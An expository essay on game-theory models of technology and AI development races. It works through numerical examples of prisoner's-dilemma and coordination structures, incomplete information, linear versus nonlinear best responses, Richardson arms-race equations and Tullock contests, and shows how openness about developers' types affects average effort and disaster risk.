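# Incomplete information and nonlinear best responses in game models of technology races

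## How a technology race is written as a game

A technology race is a contest in which two or more developers work towards the same advance and the first to reach it gains the most. The developers can be firms seeking a patent, states building a weapon or laboratories training AI systems. Economists and political scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the economic models to work from 1979 onwards on how market structure affects the speed of research. Recent models of AI development add the risk of a disaster that would harm winner and loser alike.

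A modeller writes a race as a game by specifying the developers, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a developer values an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, developers compare expected payoffs, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A developer's best response is the action that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what it expects its rivals to do. If every developer is playing a best response to the others, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and no developer can gain by changing its action alone.

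*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer to meet at the other. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium they reach.

### RAND's two-country race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a very simple model of two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could stand in for people on most tasks of economic or military value. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which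 is also positive because it can still adopt what the winner built.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The two countries are identical, so one list of expected payoffs applies to both. The numbers below use A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3.

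| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | With c = 1 | With c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating is then the better choice if

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B,

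which rearranges to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Here it equals 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever the first country does, so c drops out of the comparison and the condition becomes (0.5 − x)(A − B) > 0, which always holds. In this model, a country therefore always accelerates when its rival does, and the size of c affects only whether either country has a reason to accelerate first.

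With c = 1, the cost is below the cutoff of 1.2, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether the other holds back (7.2 against 7) or accelerates (6 against 4.8), so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium. It gives each country 6, though each would get 7 if both held back.

With c = 2, the cost is above the cutoff. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back now gets 6.2 instead of 7, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration, which gives each country 5, is also an equilibrium. This is a coordination game, like the coffee shops, except that here both sides prefer the same equilibrium. Doubt about what the rival will do can keep them from reaching it. If a country thinks its rival will accelerate with probability q, its expected gain from accelerating is 1.2 − 2(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 0.4. So a country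 that would much prefer joint restraint will race even if it thinks its rival probably won't, as long as it puts the chance that the rival will above 40%.

### What restraint can achieve alone

In the RAND table, both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. A country therefore cannot make the world any safer by holding back on its own.

Roussel and colleagues' May 2026 model concerns a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Two states each choose to race or pause, and the chance of disaster depends on the safety level of the state that wins. The safety level is 1 for a pausing state and 0.85 for a racing state, so a racing state's victory carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if the other state wins safely, and −C if control is lost, where C can be larger than 1. W is the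 winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (winner takes all).

A contest success function turns the states' positions into chances of winning. If both states make the same choice, the one ahead by a capability gap Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A small σ makes a small lead nearly decisive. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 at σ = 0.1.

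For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give two cutoffs for C. If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which cannot happen in the RAND table when x is below 0.5. Between the cutoffs, it is an equilibrium for both states to pause and also for both to race, so they face the same coordination problem as in the RAND table.

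If one state leads by enough to have a 95 percent chance of winning at equal pace, it pauses at any positive C, even against a racing rival, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, since racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5 percent to 19 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". They argue more broadly that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the feared loss is big enough, and within the model they are right. However, the size of the loss required depends heavily on σ. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the two cutoffs for evenly matched states to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which is a stretch, because the two states' chances of winning still add up to one. It works better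 as a measure of how much luck there is in the race.

Other recent models differ in similar ways. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" make the situation worse, and conditions for cooperation arise only when shared catastrophic risk is added. In the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), pausing means that nobody builds the technology, so a state compares the gamble of building it alone with nothing happening. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes a coordination game once the probability of doom exceeds 10 percent. The loser's payoff doesn't affect that cutoff, whereas the gap between first and second place makes up half of the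 formula in the RAND model. This is because the two models define restraint differently, and somebody still reaches AGI at RAND's baseline pace.

### Not knowing the rival

These models involve chance, but the developers have complete information about the game itself. In the RAND model, neither country knows who will come first, but both know A, B, c and x, and each knows that the other knows them. Under incomplete information, at least one developer is unsure of a payoff, capability or motive that matters to the game.

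Game theorists long had little to offer on games with incomplete information, because the reasoning seems never to end. The first developer's best choice depends on what it thinks the second wants, on what it thinks the second thinks the first wants, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by replacing such a game with an equivalent one that begins with a lottery. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two firms compete and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. The lottery assigns each firm a type, which covers its costs, its resources and what it has learned about the other firm. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the lottery's probabilities, a shared distribution called the common prior.

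A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives an action for each type a developer might be. Even a developer that knows its own type must consider what each of its rival's possible types would do, because it doesn't know which one it faces. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of these rules, one per developer, under which no type gains by changing its action.

With the RAND numbers and c still equal to 2, suppose that each country independently has some chance of being an eager type that values first place at 20 instead of 10. An eager country gains 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 from accelerating, which exceeds the cost, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. An ordinary country accelerates only if it puts the chance of facing an accelerating rival above 0.4. There is an equilibrium in which ordinary countries hold back if the common prior probability of being eager is 30 percent, but not if it is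 50 percent, in which case every type races. At 50 percent, there is a one-in-four chance that both countries are ordinary and race even though both would have been content to hold back had they known the other's type.

The common prior is the weakest part of the construction. According to the Ohio State University lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who seem to start from different beliefs must have received different information earlier, so the modeller should start the model before they received it. The notes call this "a matter of faith" and allow that a practical model may need to give players different priors. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit any single prior.

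### Not seeing the rival's moves

By convention, a game has incomplete information when players do not know all of its rules, including the payoffs, and imperfect information when they do not know all of the moves already made. Harsanyi warned against confusing the two, although his own method blurs the distinction by turning ignorance of a rival's payoffs into ignorance of a lottery's outcome. For races, it is useful to have a separate term, imperfect monitoring, for cases in which developers see their rivals' actions late or not at all.

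In a second version of the RAND model, monitoring can matter even when every payoff is known. Abraham and colleagues let the race run over many rounds, and in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p. The countries also collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Suppose those returns are zero, c = 1 (the prisoner's dilemma) and p = 0.5. Both countries start at the baseline, and each will accelerate permanently if it sees the other accelerate. If one country accelerates first, there is an even chance that AGI arrives in that round, in which case its expected payoff is 7.2. Otherwise it ends up in a mutual race worth 6. The average is 6.6, less than the 7 it would get by holding back, so the threat of a mutual race is enough to keep both countries at the baseline.

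If the acceleration goes unseen, no punishment follows, so the cheating country gets its payoff of 7.2 and restraint breaks down. As Abraham and colleagues point out, punishment works only if countries can detect a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh study a milder form of the same problem. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. In one variant, each firm deploys its internal progress after a fixed lag. Until then, the progress is invisible to the rival, earns no profits and creates no risk. A longer lag makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms know each other's payoffs throughout. Better inspection would ease the problem of hidden progress,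 but a country could not learn from it whether its rival was eager or ordinary.

### The assumptions to relax

Abraham and colleagues list eleven limits of their model. One is incomplete information, by which they mean private knowledge and uncertainty about others' actions and incentives. Another is differing perceptions, where countries draw different conclusions from the same information. Differing perceptions are harder to model because they conflict with the common prior.

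Roussel and colleagues' list is much the same. They leave for future work each state's uncertainty about how far ahead or behind it is, and conjecture that greater uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more cases. They also leave out the states' own, possibly unequal, beliefs about the cost of losing control. This second omission fits poorly with their argument that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but their model has a single objective cost, C, that both states know.

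Complete information is therefore the first assumption to relax. The second is a linear best response, which modellers often assume when developers choose a level of effort rather than between two options, as above. A developer's linear best response changes by a fixed amount for each unit change in the rival's effort, however far ahead or behind the developer is.

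## What linear best responses predict

Suppose that two developers choose a level of effort at the same time, such as how much to spend on research. Call the two levels e₁ and e₂, and let the first developer's payoff be

(b + t₁)e₁ + r·e₁e₂ − ½e₁².

Here b is a constant shared by both developers, and t₁ is the first developer's type, in this case its eagerness to race. The middle term makes the value of a developer's effort depend on its rival's effort. The last term is a cost that rises at an increasing rate with effort. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2026) uses a payoff of this kind for firms that compete on price or quantity.

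A small increase in effort changes the payoff at the rate b + t₁ + r·e₂ − e₁. The developer gains from more effort while this is positive and from less effort while it is negative, so its best response is

e₁ = b + t₁ + r·e₂.

In a linear best response, a player's effort equals a constant, plus the player's type, plus a slope times the rival's effort. The response is linear because the payoff is quadratic, meaning it contains no power higher than two, and economists call such games linear-quadratic. Modellers choose this form mainly because they can solve the equations by hand, and nothing about technology races implies it.

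The second developer's best response has the same form. Substituting one into the other gives

e₁ = b/(1 − r) + (t₁ + r·t₂)/(1 − r²).

With b = 10, r = 0.5 and both types at zero, each developer chooses an effort of 20. If the first developer's type then rises by 3, its own effort rises by 4 and its rival's by 2. The first developer's effort rises by one unit more than its type because it responds in turn to its rival's increase.

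This equilibrium is unique and stable if r lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one developer departs from it by 8 units and the two then take turns to respond. The departures shrink from 8 to 4 to 2 if the slope is 0.5, but grow from 8 to 12 to 18 if it is 1.5. Below −1 they also grow, but the two developers depart in opposite directions. The permitted range narrows as developers are added. If each responds with slope r to the effort of every rival, the range for n developers is −1 to 1/(n − 1), as Bonatti and colleagues assume. A slope of 0.5 is therefore within the range for two developers but at its upper limit for three. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, use the same upper limit to guarantee a unique and stable Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

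When the slope is positive, efforts are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one developer makes more effort worthwhile for the other. When it is negative, they are strategic substitutes, and a developer reduces its effort as its rival's increases. Bonatti and colleagues give prices as an example of complements, because a firm can charge more when its competitor does, and quantities as an example of substitutes, because a competitor's output lowers the price that everyone receives. Efforts in the RAND race are complements, since a country gains more from accelerating if its rival accelerates too. Because a linear best response has a constant slope, efforts must be either complements or substitutes throughout, so it cannot represent a developer that competes hard against a close rival and gives up against a distant one.

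### Richardson's arms race

The most influential linear model of a race came from a physicist. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of them. If x and y are the arms levels of two nations, Richardson's equations are

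dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arms levels change. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients α and β measure how strongly expense and fatigue limit each nation's buildup, and g and h represent grievances that don't depend on the other side's arms.

Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so his nations do not maximise a payoff. But a nation's arms stop changing when x = (k/α)y + g/α, which has the same form as a linear best response with slope k/α. Smith notes that later theorists derived equations of this type by assuming that nations optimise.

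The equilibrium is stable if the product of the restraint coefficients, αβ, exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients, kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. The condition is equivalent to the product of the two slopes, k/α and l/β, being below 1, so it extends the earlier condition to unequal rivals. With k = l = 1, α = β = 2 and g = h = 20, each slope is 0.5 and both nations settle at 20.

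Linear best responses allow few kinds of path. In the stable case, both nations approach the same equilibrium from any starting point. They cannot cycle around it, because the equation for departures from equilibrium always has two real roots and cycles require complex ones. In the unstable case, arms grow or fall without limit unless the nations start exactly on the line between the two outcomes. Richardson allowed for negative values by treating x and y as arms minus cooperation, which he measured by trade. Delays and nonlinear responses permit other paths, though *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps a similar dividing line, between containment and runaway, in its model of AI attack and defence.

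Two nations that bear each other goodwill can still end up in a runaway race. Suppose k = l = 1, α = β = 0.8 and g = h = −4, where the negative values of g and h represent goodwill. The line dividing disarmament from a race then passes through the point where each side's arms level is 20. The nations disarm if both start at 19 and race if both start at 21. Richardson suspected that observers often mistake this kind of defensiveness for aggression.

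The equations also predict that if two nations have the same coefficients and grievances, the gap x − y shrinks at the rate k + α, even when the total grows without bound. A lasting lead requires a lasting difference between the nations, such as unequal grievances.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the figures. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When Richardson plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the four points fell close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73 per year. On that line, the increase was zero when spending was about £195 million, and the amount spent above that level roughly doubled every year.

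The fit is striking but is weak evidence of a race. Richardson assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients and added their equations together, so his line measures only k − α. Budgets that grew faster as they got larger, with no reaction to the enemy, could have produced the same line. Smith points out that exponential growth can come from pressures inside each country, and concludes that later studies found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 looked like a better case, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

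Richardson also considered nations that react to the gap between their rival's arms and their own, replacing ky with K(y − x). The slope becomes K/(K + α), which is always below 1, so the race is always stable. This implies that wanting only to keep level with a rival, however strongly, cannot cause a runaway race in a linear model. Richardson thought this version inadequate because runaway races do occur.

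### Why information leaves average effort unchanged

So far, each developer has known its rival's type. Under incomplete information, it must respond to the effort it expects:

e₁ = b + t₁ + r × (developer 1's forecast of e₂).

Now average both sides over all the types the developers might have, using the common prior. Developer 1's forecast will be too high in some cases and too low in others, but its average equals the true average of e₂. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it holds however much or little the developer has learned, provided that it forecasts with the same probabilities used for the averaging. Hence

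average e₁ = b + average t₁ + r × average e₂,

and likewise for developer 2. These two equations determine both averages, and nothing in them refers to what anyone knows. If types average zero, each developer's average effort is b/(1 − r). Changing what the developers know can alter only how effort is spread around that average.

An example with b = 10 and r = 0.5, as before, shows the size of the effect. Each developer's type is +4 (eager) or −4 (reluctant) with equal probability, independently of the other's.

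If types are private, each developer expects an average effort of 20 from its rival, whatever its own type. An eager developer therefore chooses 10 + 4 + 10 = 24 and a reluctant one chooses 16. The average effort is 20. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is 16.

If types are public, two eager developers choose 28 each and two reluctant ones choose 12 each. In a mixed pair, the eager developer chooses about 22.7 and the reluctant one about 17.3. The average is still 20, but the variance is now (64 + 64 + 7.1 + 7.1)/4, or about 35.6. Effort varies more because two eager developers who know each other's types both raise their effort, while two reluctant ones both lower theirs.

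| What the developers know | Average effort of each | Variance of each developer's effort | Variance of total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Own type only | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Own type, and developer 2 also knows developer 1's | 20 | 28.4 (developer 1), 23.1 (developer 2) | 80 |
| Both types | 20 | 35.6 | 128 |

The third row is a simple case of one-sided espionage, in which developer 1 is aware that its rival knows its type. Developer 1's effort varies more than when types are private, even though it has learned nothing about its rival. An eager developer 1 expects its rival to react to its eagerness, and it adjusts its own effort to that reaction too.

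*Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) gives the general result. Its main model has a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone, who respond to the average action and to an unknown state of the world that affects them all. The mean action is the same in every equilibrium, whatever signals the players receive. This also holds for a finite number of players, for private types that average zero and for distributions other than the normal one, so it covers the two developers above. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2024) states more broadly that, with quadratic payoffs, the restriction on the mean holds in any equilibrium and under any information.

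With a continuum of players, the average action differs from its full-information value in almost every state, because players with noisy signals respond less to the state than fully informed players do. The two averages agree only once one averages over states as well. Bergemann and Morris write that they are equal for every realisation of the state, but their own formulas imply otherwise. The developers above show the same pattern. Two eager developers choose 24 each when types are private and 28 when they are public, and two reluctant ones choose 16 and 12. The theorem therefore applies to the average over all the pairs that might have existed, and does not predict what a particular pair will do after learning each other's types.

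Bergemann and Morris also consider an outsider who knows the averages, variances and correlations of the players' actions and of the state, but not what the players knew. Any value of r below 1 can fit such data under some assumption about the players' information. Two laboratories whose spending rises together may be reacting to each other, or they may have read the same news about what is technically possible.

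### Where the result fails

Effort cannot fall below zero, but the linear formula does not include this limit. With the slope still at 0.5 and the types at ±4, but b lowered to 1, the formula gives an average effort of 2 whether types are private or public. When the limit is applied, reluctant developers choose 0 in both cases. With private types, eager developers choose about 6.7, for an average of 3.3. With public types, an eager developer chooses 10 against another eager developer and 5 against a reluctant one, for an average of 3.75. Making types public therefore raises average effort by an eighth.

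Floors elsewhere in a model can be harder to spot. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in “Linear” Cournot Models with Private Information About Costs* (Hurkens, 2012) studies firms that choose how much to produce when the price falls in a straight line as total output rises but cannot go below zero. In one example, each of three firms has a 60 percent chance of having no costs and otherwise has costs too high to produce at all. The standard linear method finds one equilibrium, in which low-cost firms produce 5/16 each. Hurkens finds another in which they produce 4/11, about 16 percent more. In that equilibrium the price sometimes hits zero, and because extra output cannot push it any lower, firms have less reason to limit production. Two firms never reach this floor in Hurkens's model, so the problem arises only with three or more. Hurkens also describes earlier work in which a price floor reverses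 standard conclusions about sharing information on demand, so that sharing can raise firms' profits and harm society.

The result fails when developers have different priors, even if every best response is linear. Suppose again that b = 10 and that half of all developers are eager, but each believes its rival is eager with probability 0.75 and knows that its rival holds the same belief about it. Each then expects an effort of 24 from its rival, so eager developers choose 26 and reluctant ones 18. Average effort is 22, and it drops to 20 if types become public. If each developer instead believed its rival was eager with probability 0.25, average effort would be 18, and making types public would raise it to 20. The averaging step fails because the developers' forecasts are no longer correct on average. Bergemann and Morris restrict their analysis to common priors. AI developers are probably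 less likely to meet this condition than any of the others the result requires, because they have no long record of similar races from which to learn the same odds.

Curvature in the best responses also affects how information changes average effort. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, study games of strategic complements in which players receive better private signals. Their result depends on the marginal payoff, the gain from a little more effort. If it is convex (curving upwards) in every player's action, and the complementarities strengthen as actions rise, better information raises average effort as well as spreading it out. If it is concave (curving downwards) and the complementarities weaken, better information lowers the average. Quadratic games satisfy both sets of conditions, so better information leaves average effort unchanged.

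A small amount of curvature is enough for information to change average effort. If the best response is instead e₁ = 15 + t₁ + e₂²/80, its slope is 0.5 when the rival's effort is 20. When neither developer knows any types, there are two equilibria, one with both efforts at 20 and one with both at 60. Starting from the lower equilibrium, average effort rises from 20 to 20.4 when each developer learns its own type, and to about 21.1 when types become public. A developer can no longer choose its effort from a forecast of the rival's average effort alone, because the average of the rival's squared effort is larger than the square of its average effort. The Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno theorem requires complements throughout, so it does not cover contest payoffs, whose best responses typically rise and then fall.

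### Disaster risk can change anyway

Even where the result holds, it determines only average effort. Average effort would also determine average risk if the chance of disaster rose in proportion to total effort, but if risk is a nonlinear function of effort, average risk also depends on how much effort varies.

In the example with b = 10 and r = 0.5, total effort is 32, 40 or 48 when types are private and 24, 40 or 56 when they are public. In both cases the middle value has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. If the chance of disaster is total effort squared, divided by 10,000, it is 16 percent when total effort is 40. It averages 16.3 percent with private types and 17.3 percent with public ones.

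Thresholds can have a much larger effect. If there is a 10 percent chance of disaster whenever total effort exceeds 50, and none otherwise, the risk is zero when types are private and averages 2.5 percent when they are public. If the threshold is 30 instead, total effort always exceeds it when types are private, so the risk is 10 percent. When types are public, effort stays below the threshold a quarter of the time, which lowers the average risk to 7.5 percent. Openness therefore makes this race safer if ordinary races are already dangerous, but not if the danger lies mostly in unusually intense ones.

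The developers themselves prefer openness in both cases, as long as their payoffs do not include the disaster. At a best response, a developer's expected payoff in this game is half the average of its squared effort. This is 208 with private types and about 218 with public ones.

The effect on total effort is different when efforts are strategic substitutes. With a slope of −0.5, and b raised to 30 to keep average effort at 20, making types public still raises the variance of each developer's effort from 16 to 35.6. But it lowers the variance of the total from 32 to about 14, because when one developer works harder, the other now works less. Under the squared formula, average risk falls slightly, from 16.3 to 16.1 percent. Making types public reduces risk in this way only if disaster depends on total effort. If each developer's own effort creates a separate danger that rises with its square,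 making types public increases the risk whether efforts are complements or substitutes.

If the developers bear the loss themselves, each payoff falls by D(e₁ + e₂)², where D measures the harm from a disaster whose probability rises with the square of total effort. The payoffs are still quadratic, so information still doesn't change average effort, but the slope of the best response becomes (r − 2D)/(1 + 2D). With r = 0.5, the slope is negative for any D above 0.25. The developers' efforts are then substitutes rather than complements, so each developer does less when its rival does more.

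## Best responses that rise and then fall

In Gordon Tullock's contest model, the one economists use most, a developer's chance of winning is its own effort divided by total effort, as in a lottery where each unit of effort is one ticket. *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* (Wasser, 2010) lists lobbying, research races, elections, litigation and war among the situations that contest models describe.

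If winning is worth V, and the developer and its rival spend e and b, the developer's expected payoff is

V·e/(e + b) − e.

A small increase in effort changes this payoff at the rate Vb/(e + b)² − 1. Setting the rate to zero gives the best response:

e = √(Vb) − b.

The formula holds while b is below V. If the rival spends V or more, the best response is to spend nothing. With V = 100, the responses are as follows.

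| Rival's effort | Best response | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 64 | 16 | −0.38 |
| 100 or more | 0 | – |

A developer spending 9 against a rival that spends 1 already wins 90 percent of the time, so spending more adds little. Spending more also adds little against a rival that spends 64, because each extra unit is a small share of the total. Extra spending is most worthwhile when the two spend similar amounts.

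The slope of the curve is (e − b)/(2b), so its sign depends on which developer spends more. The developer that spends more responds to an increase in its rival's spending by raising its own, while the one that spends less responds by cutting back. Efforts are therefore strategic complements for the higher spender and strategic substitutes for the lower spender.

In equilibrium, two identical developers spend 25 each, and the slope of the best response there is zero. A linear approximation at that point therefore predicts that a developer will spend 25 whatever its rival does. This is accurate for small changes in the rival's spending, but it is off by 9 if the rival spends 64 and by 25 if the rival spends 100. Someone who fitted a straight line to data from near the equilibrium could conclude that the developers were ignoring each other.

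The flat spot also removes any advantage from moving first. If one developer commits to an effort x and its rival then responds, the first developer's payoff is 10√x − x, which is highest at x = 25, the same effort it would choose if both moved at once. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) credits this equivalence to Linster, and shows that when more players move in turn, even a small number can spend almost the whole value of the prize. The equivalence depends on both developers valuing the prize equally. If the first mover values winning at 160 and its rival values it at 100, they spend about 38 and 24 when they choose at the same time. If the first mover can commit, it spends 64 and the rival drops to 16.

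With three identical developers, the slope falls from zero to −1/4. Each developer spends about 22.2 and would cut its spending by a quarter of a unit for each extra unit its rivals spent in total.

### Doubt about a rival's effort

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will spend 10 or 40 with equal probability. The average is 25, so a developer with a linear best response would act as if the rival were certain to spend 25. In the Tullock contest, the best response solves

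½ × 1000/(e + 10)² + ½ × 4000/(e + 40)² = 1,

which gives an effort of about 22.2 instead of 25.

For a developer already spending 25, one more unit of effort costs 1. That unit is worth 1 if the rival also spends 25, but only 0.82 if the rival spends 10 and 0.95 if it spends 40. Extra effort is therefore worth less when the developer is unsure whether its rival spends 10 or 40 than when it knows the rival spends 25, because the race is uneven in either case.

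Doubt about a rival's effort restrains a developer in a close race but encourages one that expects to be far behind. The best response to a rival that spends exactly 81 is 9. If the rival will instead spend 62 or 100 with equal probability, the best response rises to about 10.5. The possible gain from facing a weaker rival outweighs the possible loss from facing a stronger one. Small amounts of doubt raise the best response when the rival's expected effort is more than twice the developer's own.

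### Private values and costs

A developer is usually uncertain about a rival's effort because it doesn't know the rival's type, and the rival is also choosing a best response. Suppose everyone knows that developer 1 values winning at 100. Developer 2 values it at 40 or 160 with equal probability, and only developer 2 knows which. In equilibrium, developer 1 spends about 21.4, and developer 2 spends about 7.9 if its value is low and 37.1 if it is high. If both knew that developer 2's value was 100, each would spend 25. Hurley and Shogren studied this one-sided case in *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information* (1998) and found that the uninformed player's effort falls as the risk it faces rises.

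Now suppose both developers have private values, each independently 160 (eager) or 40 (reluctant) with equal probability. An eager developer spends 32.8 and a reluctant one 8.2, for an average of 20.5. If the values are public, an eager developer spends 40 against another eager one and 25.6 against a reluctant one, which also averages 32.8. A reluctant developer spends 10 against another reluctant one and 6.4 against an eager one, which again averages 8.2. Making the values public changes spending in each pairing but leaves average spending the same.

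Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking with Private Values*, found the two kinds of contest equally efficient and the players indifferent between them. They also found that players compete less aggressively when the contest is more likely to be lopsided, either because the possible values are further apart or because the players' values are less correlated. In the example above, moving the two values to 190 and 10 keeps the average value at 100 but lowers average effort from 20.5 to 14.9.

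This resembles the linear result that information leaves average effort unchanged, but it holds under much narrower conditions. If neither developer knows its own value, each acts on the average of 100 and spends 25, so learning its own value changes average effort. Wasser shows that the equality of average effort under private and public types also depends on even odds. With the same two values but different odds, average effort per developer is as follows.

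| Chance of being eager | Nobody knows any values | Each knows its own | Both values are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 80% | 34 | 29.9 | 31.1 |

Openness therefore lowers average effort when eager developers are rare, because it mostly reveals mismatches, which discourage both sides. It raises average effort when eager developers are common, because it then mostly reveals that two eager developers are facing each other.

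Average effort is often nearly the same whether types are private or public. Wasser also calculates effort for a prize of 1 when costs per unit of effort are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With two players, average effort per player is 0.2622 if costs are private and 0.2616 if they are public. With five players, it is 0.1786 and 0.1706, a difference of about 5 percent. Giving each player a few free lottery tickets, which makes the result depend more on luck, can make effort higher when costs are public. Hurley and Shogren similarly conclude in *Asymmetric information contests* (1998) that ignoring private information biases predictions of a contest's efficiency, but in no consistent direction.

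What is unknown can matter more than which developers don't know it. In a variant of the 50 percent case, both developers value winning at 100, but each has a cost of either 0.625 or 2.5 per unit of effort. A developer that knows its own cost faces the same decision as before, so average effort is still 20.5 whether types are private or public. If nobody knows any costs, each developer acts on the average cost of 1.5625 and exerts an effort of 16, compared with 25 when nobody knew any values. The results differ because effort against an equal rival is proportional to value but inversely proportional to cost.

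Wasser proves a general version of both results. When costs are uncertain and all players have the same expected cost, total effort is lowest if nobody knows any costs. When values are uncertain, two players with the same expected value put in more effort when neither knows any values than when each knows its own, as long as luck plays a small enough part. Whether uncertainty slows a race can therefore depend on whether developers are unsure how much the technology is worth or how hard it is to build.

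In a two-player contest with private costs, no type spends more than it would against a rival known to have the same cost, whatever the distribution of costs. In the example, eager developers spend 32.8 rather than 40, and reluctant ones spend 8.2 rather than 10. Wasser's numerical results suggest that this limit fails with three or more players.

Developers may also share the same value for winning without all knowing what it is. This may be closer to the situation of AI laboratories, which are all unsure how much an advance would be worth. Suppose the value to both of two developers is either 40 or 160, with equal probability. If both know the value, they each spend 10 or 40, and if neither knows it, they each spend 25, so average effort is the same. If only one knows the value, that developer spends 7.5 or 37.5, while the other spends 22.5. Both average 22.5, so unequal knowledge makes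 this race less intense than either shared knowledge or shared ignorance.

The informed developer wins only about 44 percent of the time because it makes little effort when the prize is small. But it wins 62.5 percent of the valuable prizes and has the higher expected payoff, 32.5 against 22.5. *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2013) proves that in such contests the players' expected efforts are equal and the better-informed player wins less than half the time.

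These examples assume that every unit of effort costs the same. *Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) shows that better shared information lowers expected effort if the diseconomies of scale grow quickly, and raises it if they grow slowly. For example, if an effort of e costs e²/50, two developers that don't know the shared value still exert an effort of 25 each. Once both know it, they each exert about 15.8 or 31.6, depending on the value, which averages 23.7.

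Most contests with private types have no simple solution. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) gives an exception that uses a cubic formula for the chance of winning. Each player's effort is then a linear function of its own cost, although the contest is not linear-quadratic. Expected effort depends only on the mean and variance of costs. In the linear model of the previous section, it depended only on the mean.

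### Leaders and laggards in research races

Most research takes several steps, and a developer that completes one is closer to the prize when the next begins. Suppose each step is a separate Tullock contest, and the first developer to complete all its steps wins 100. We can solve this game by working backwards. When each developer has one step left, they play the contest above, so each spends 25 and expects a payoff of 25 after its costs.

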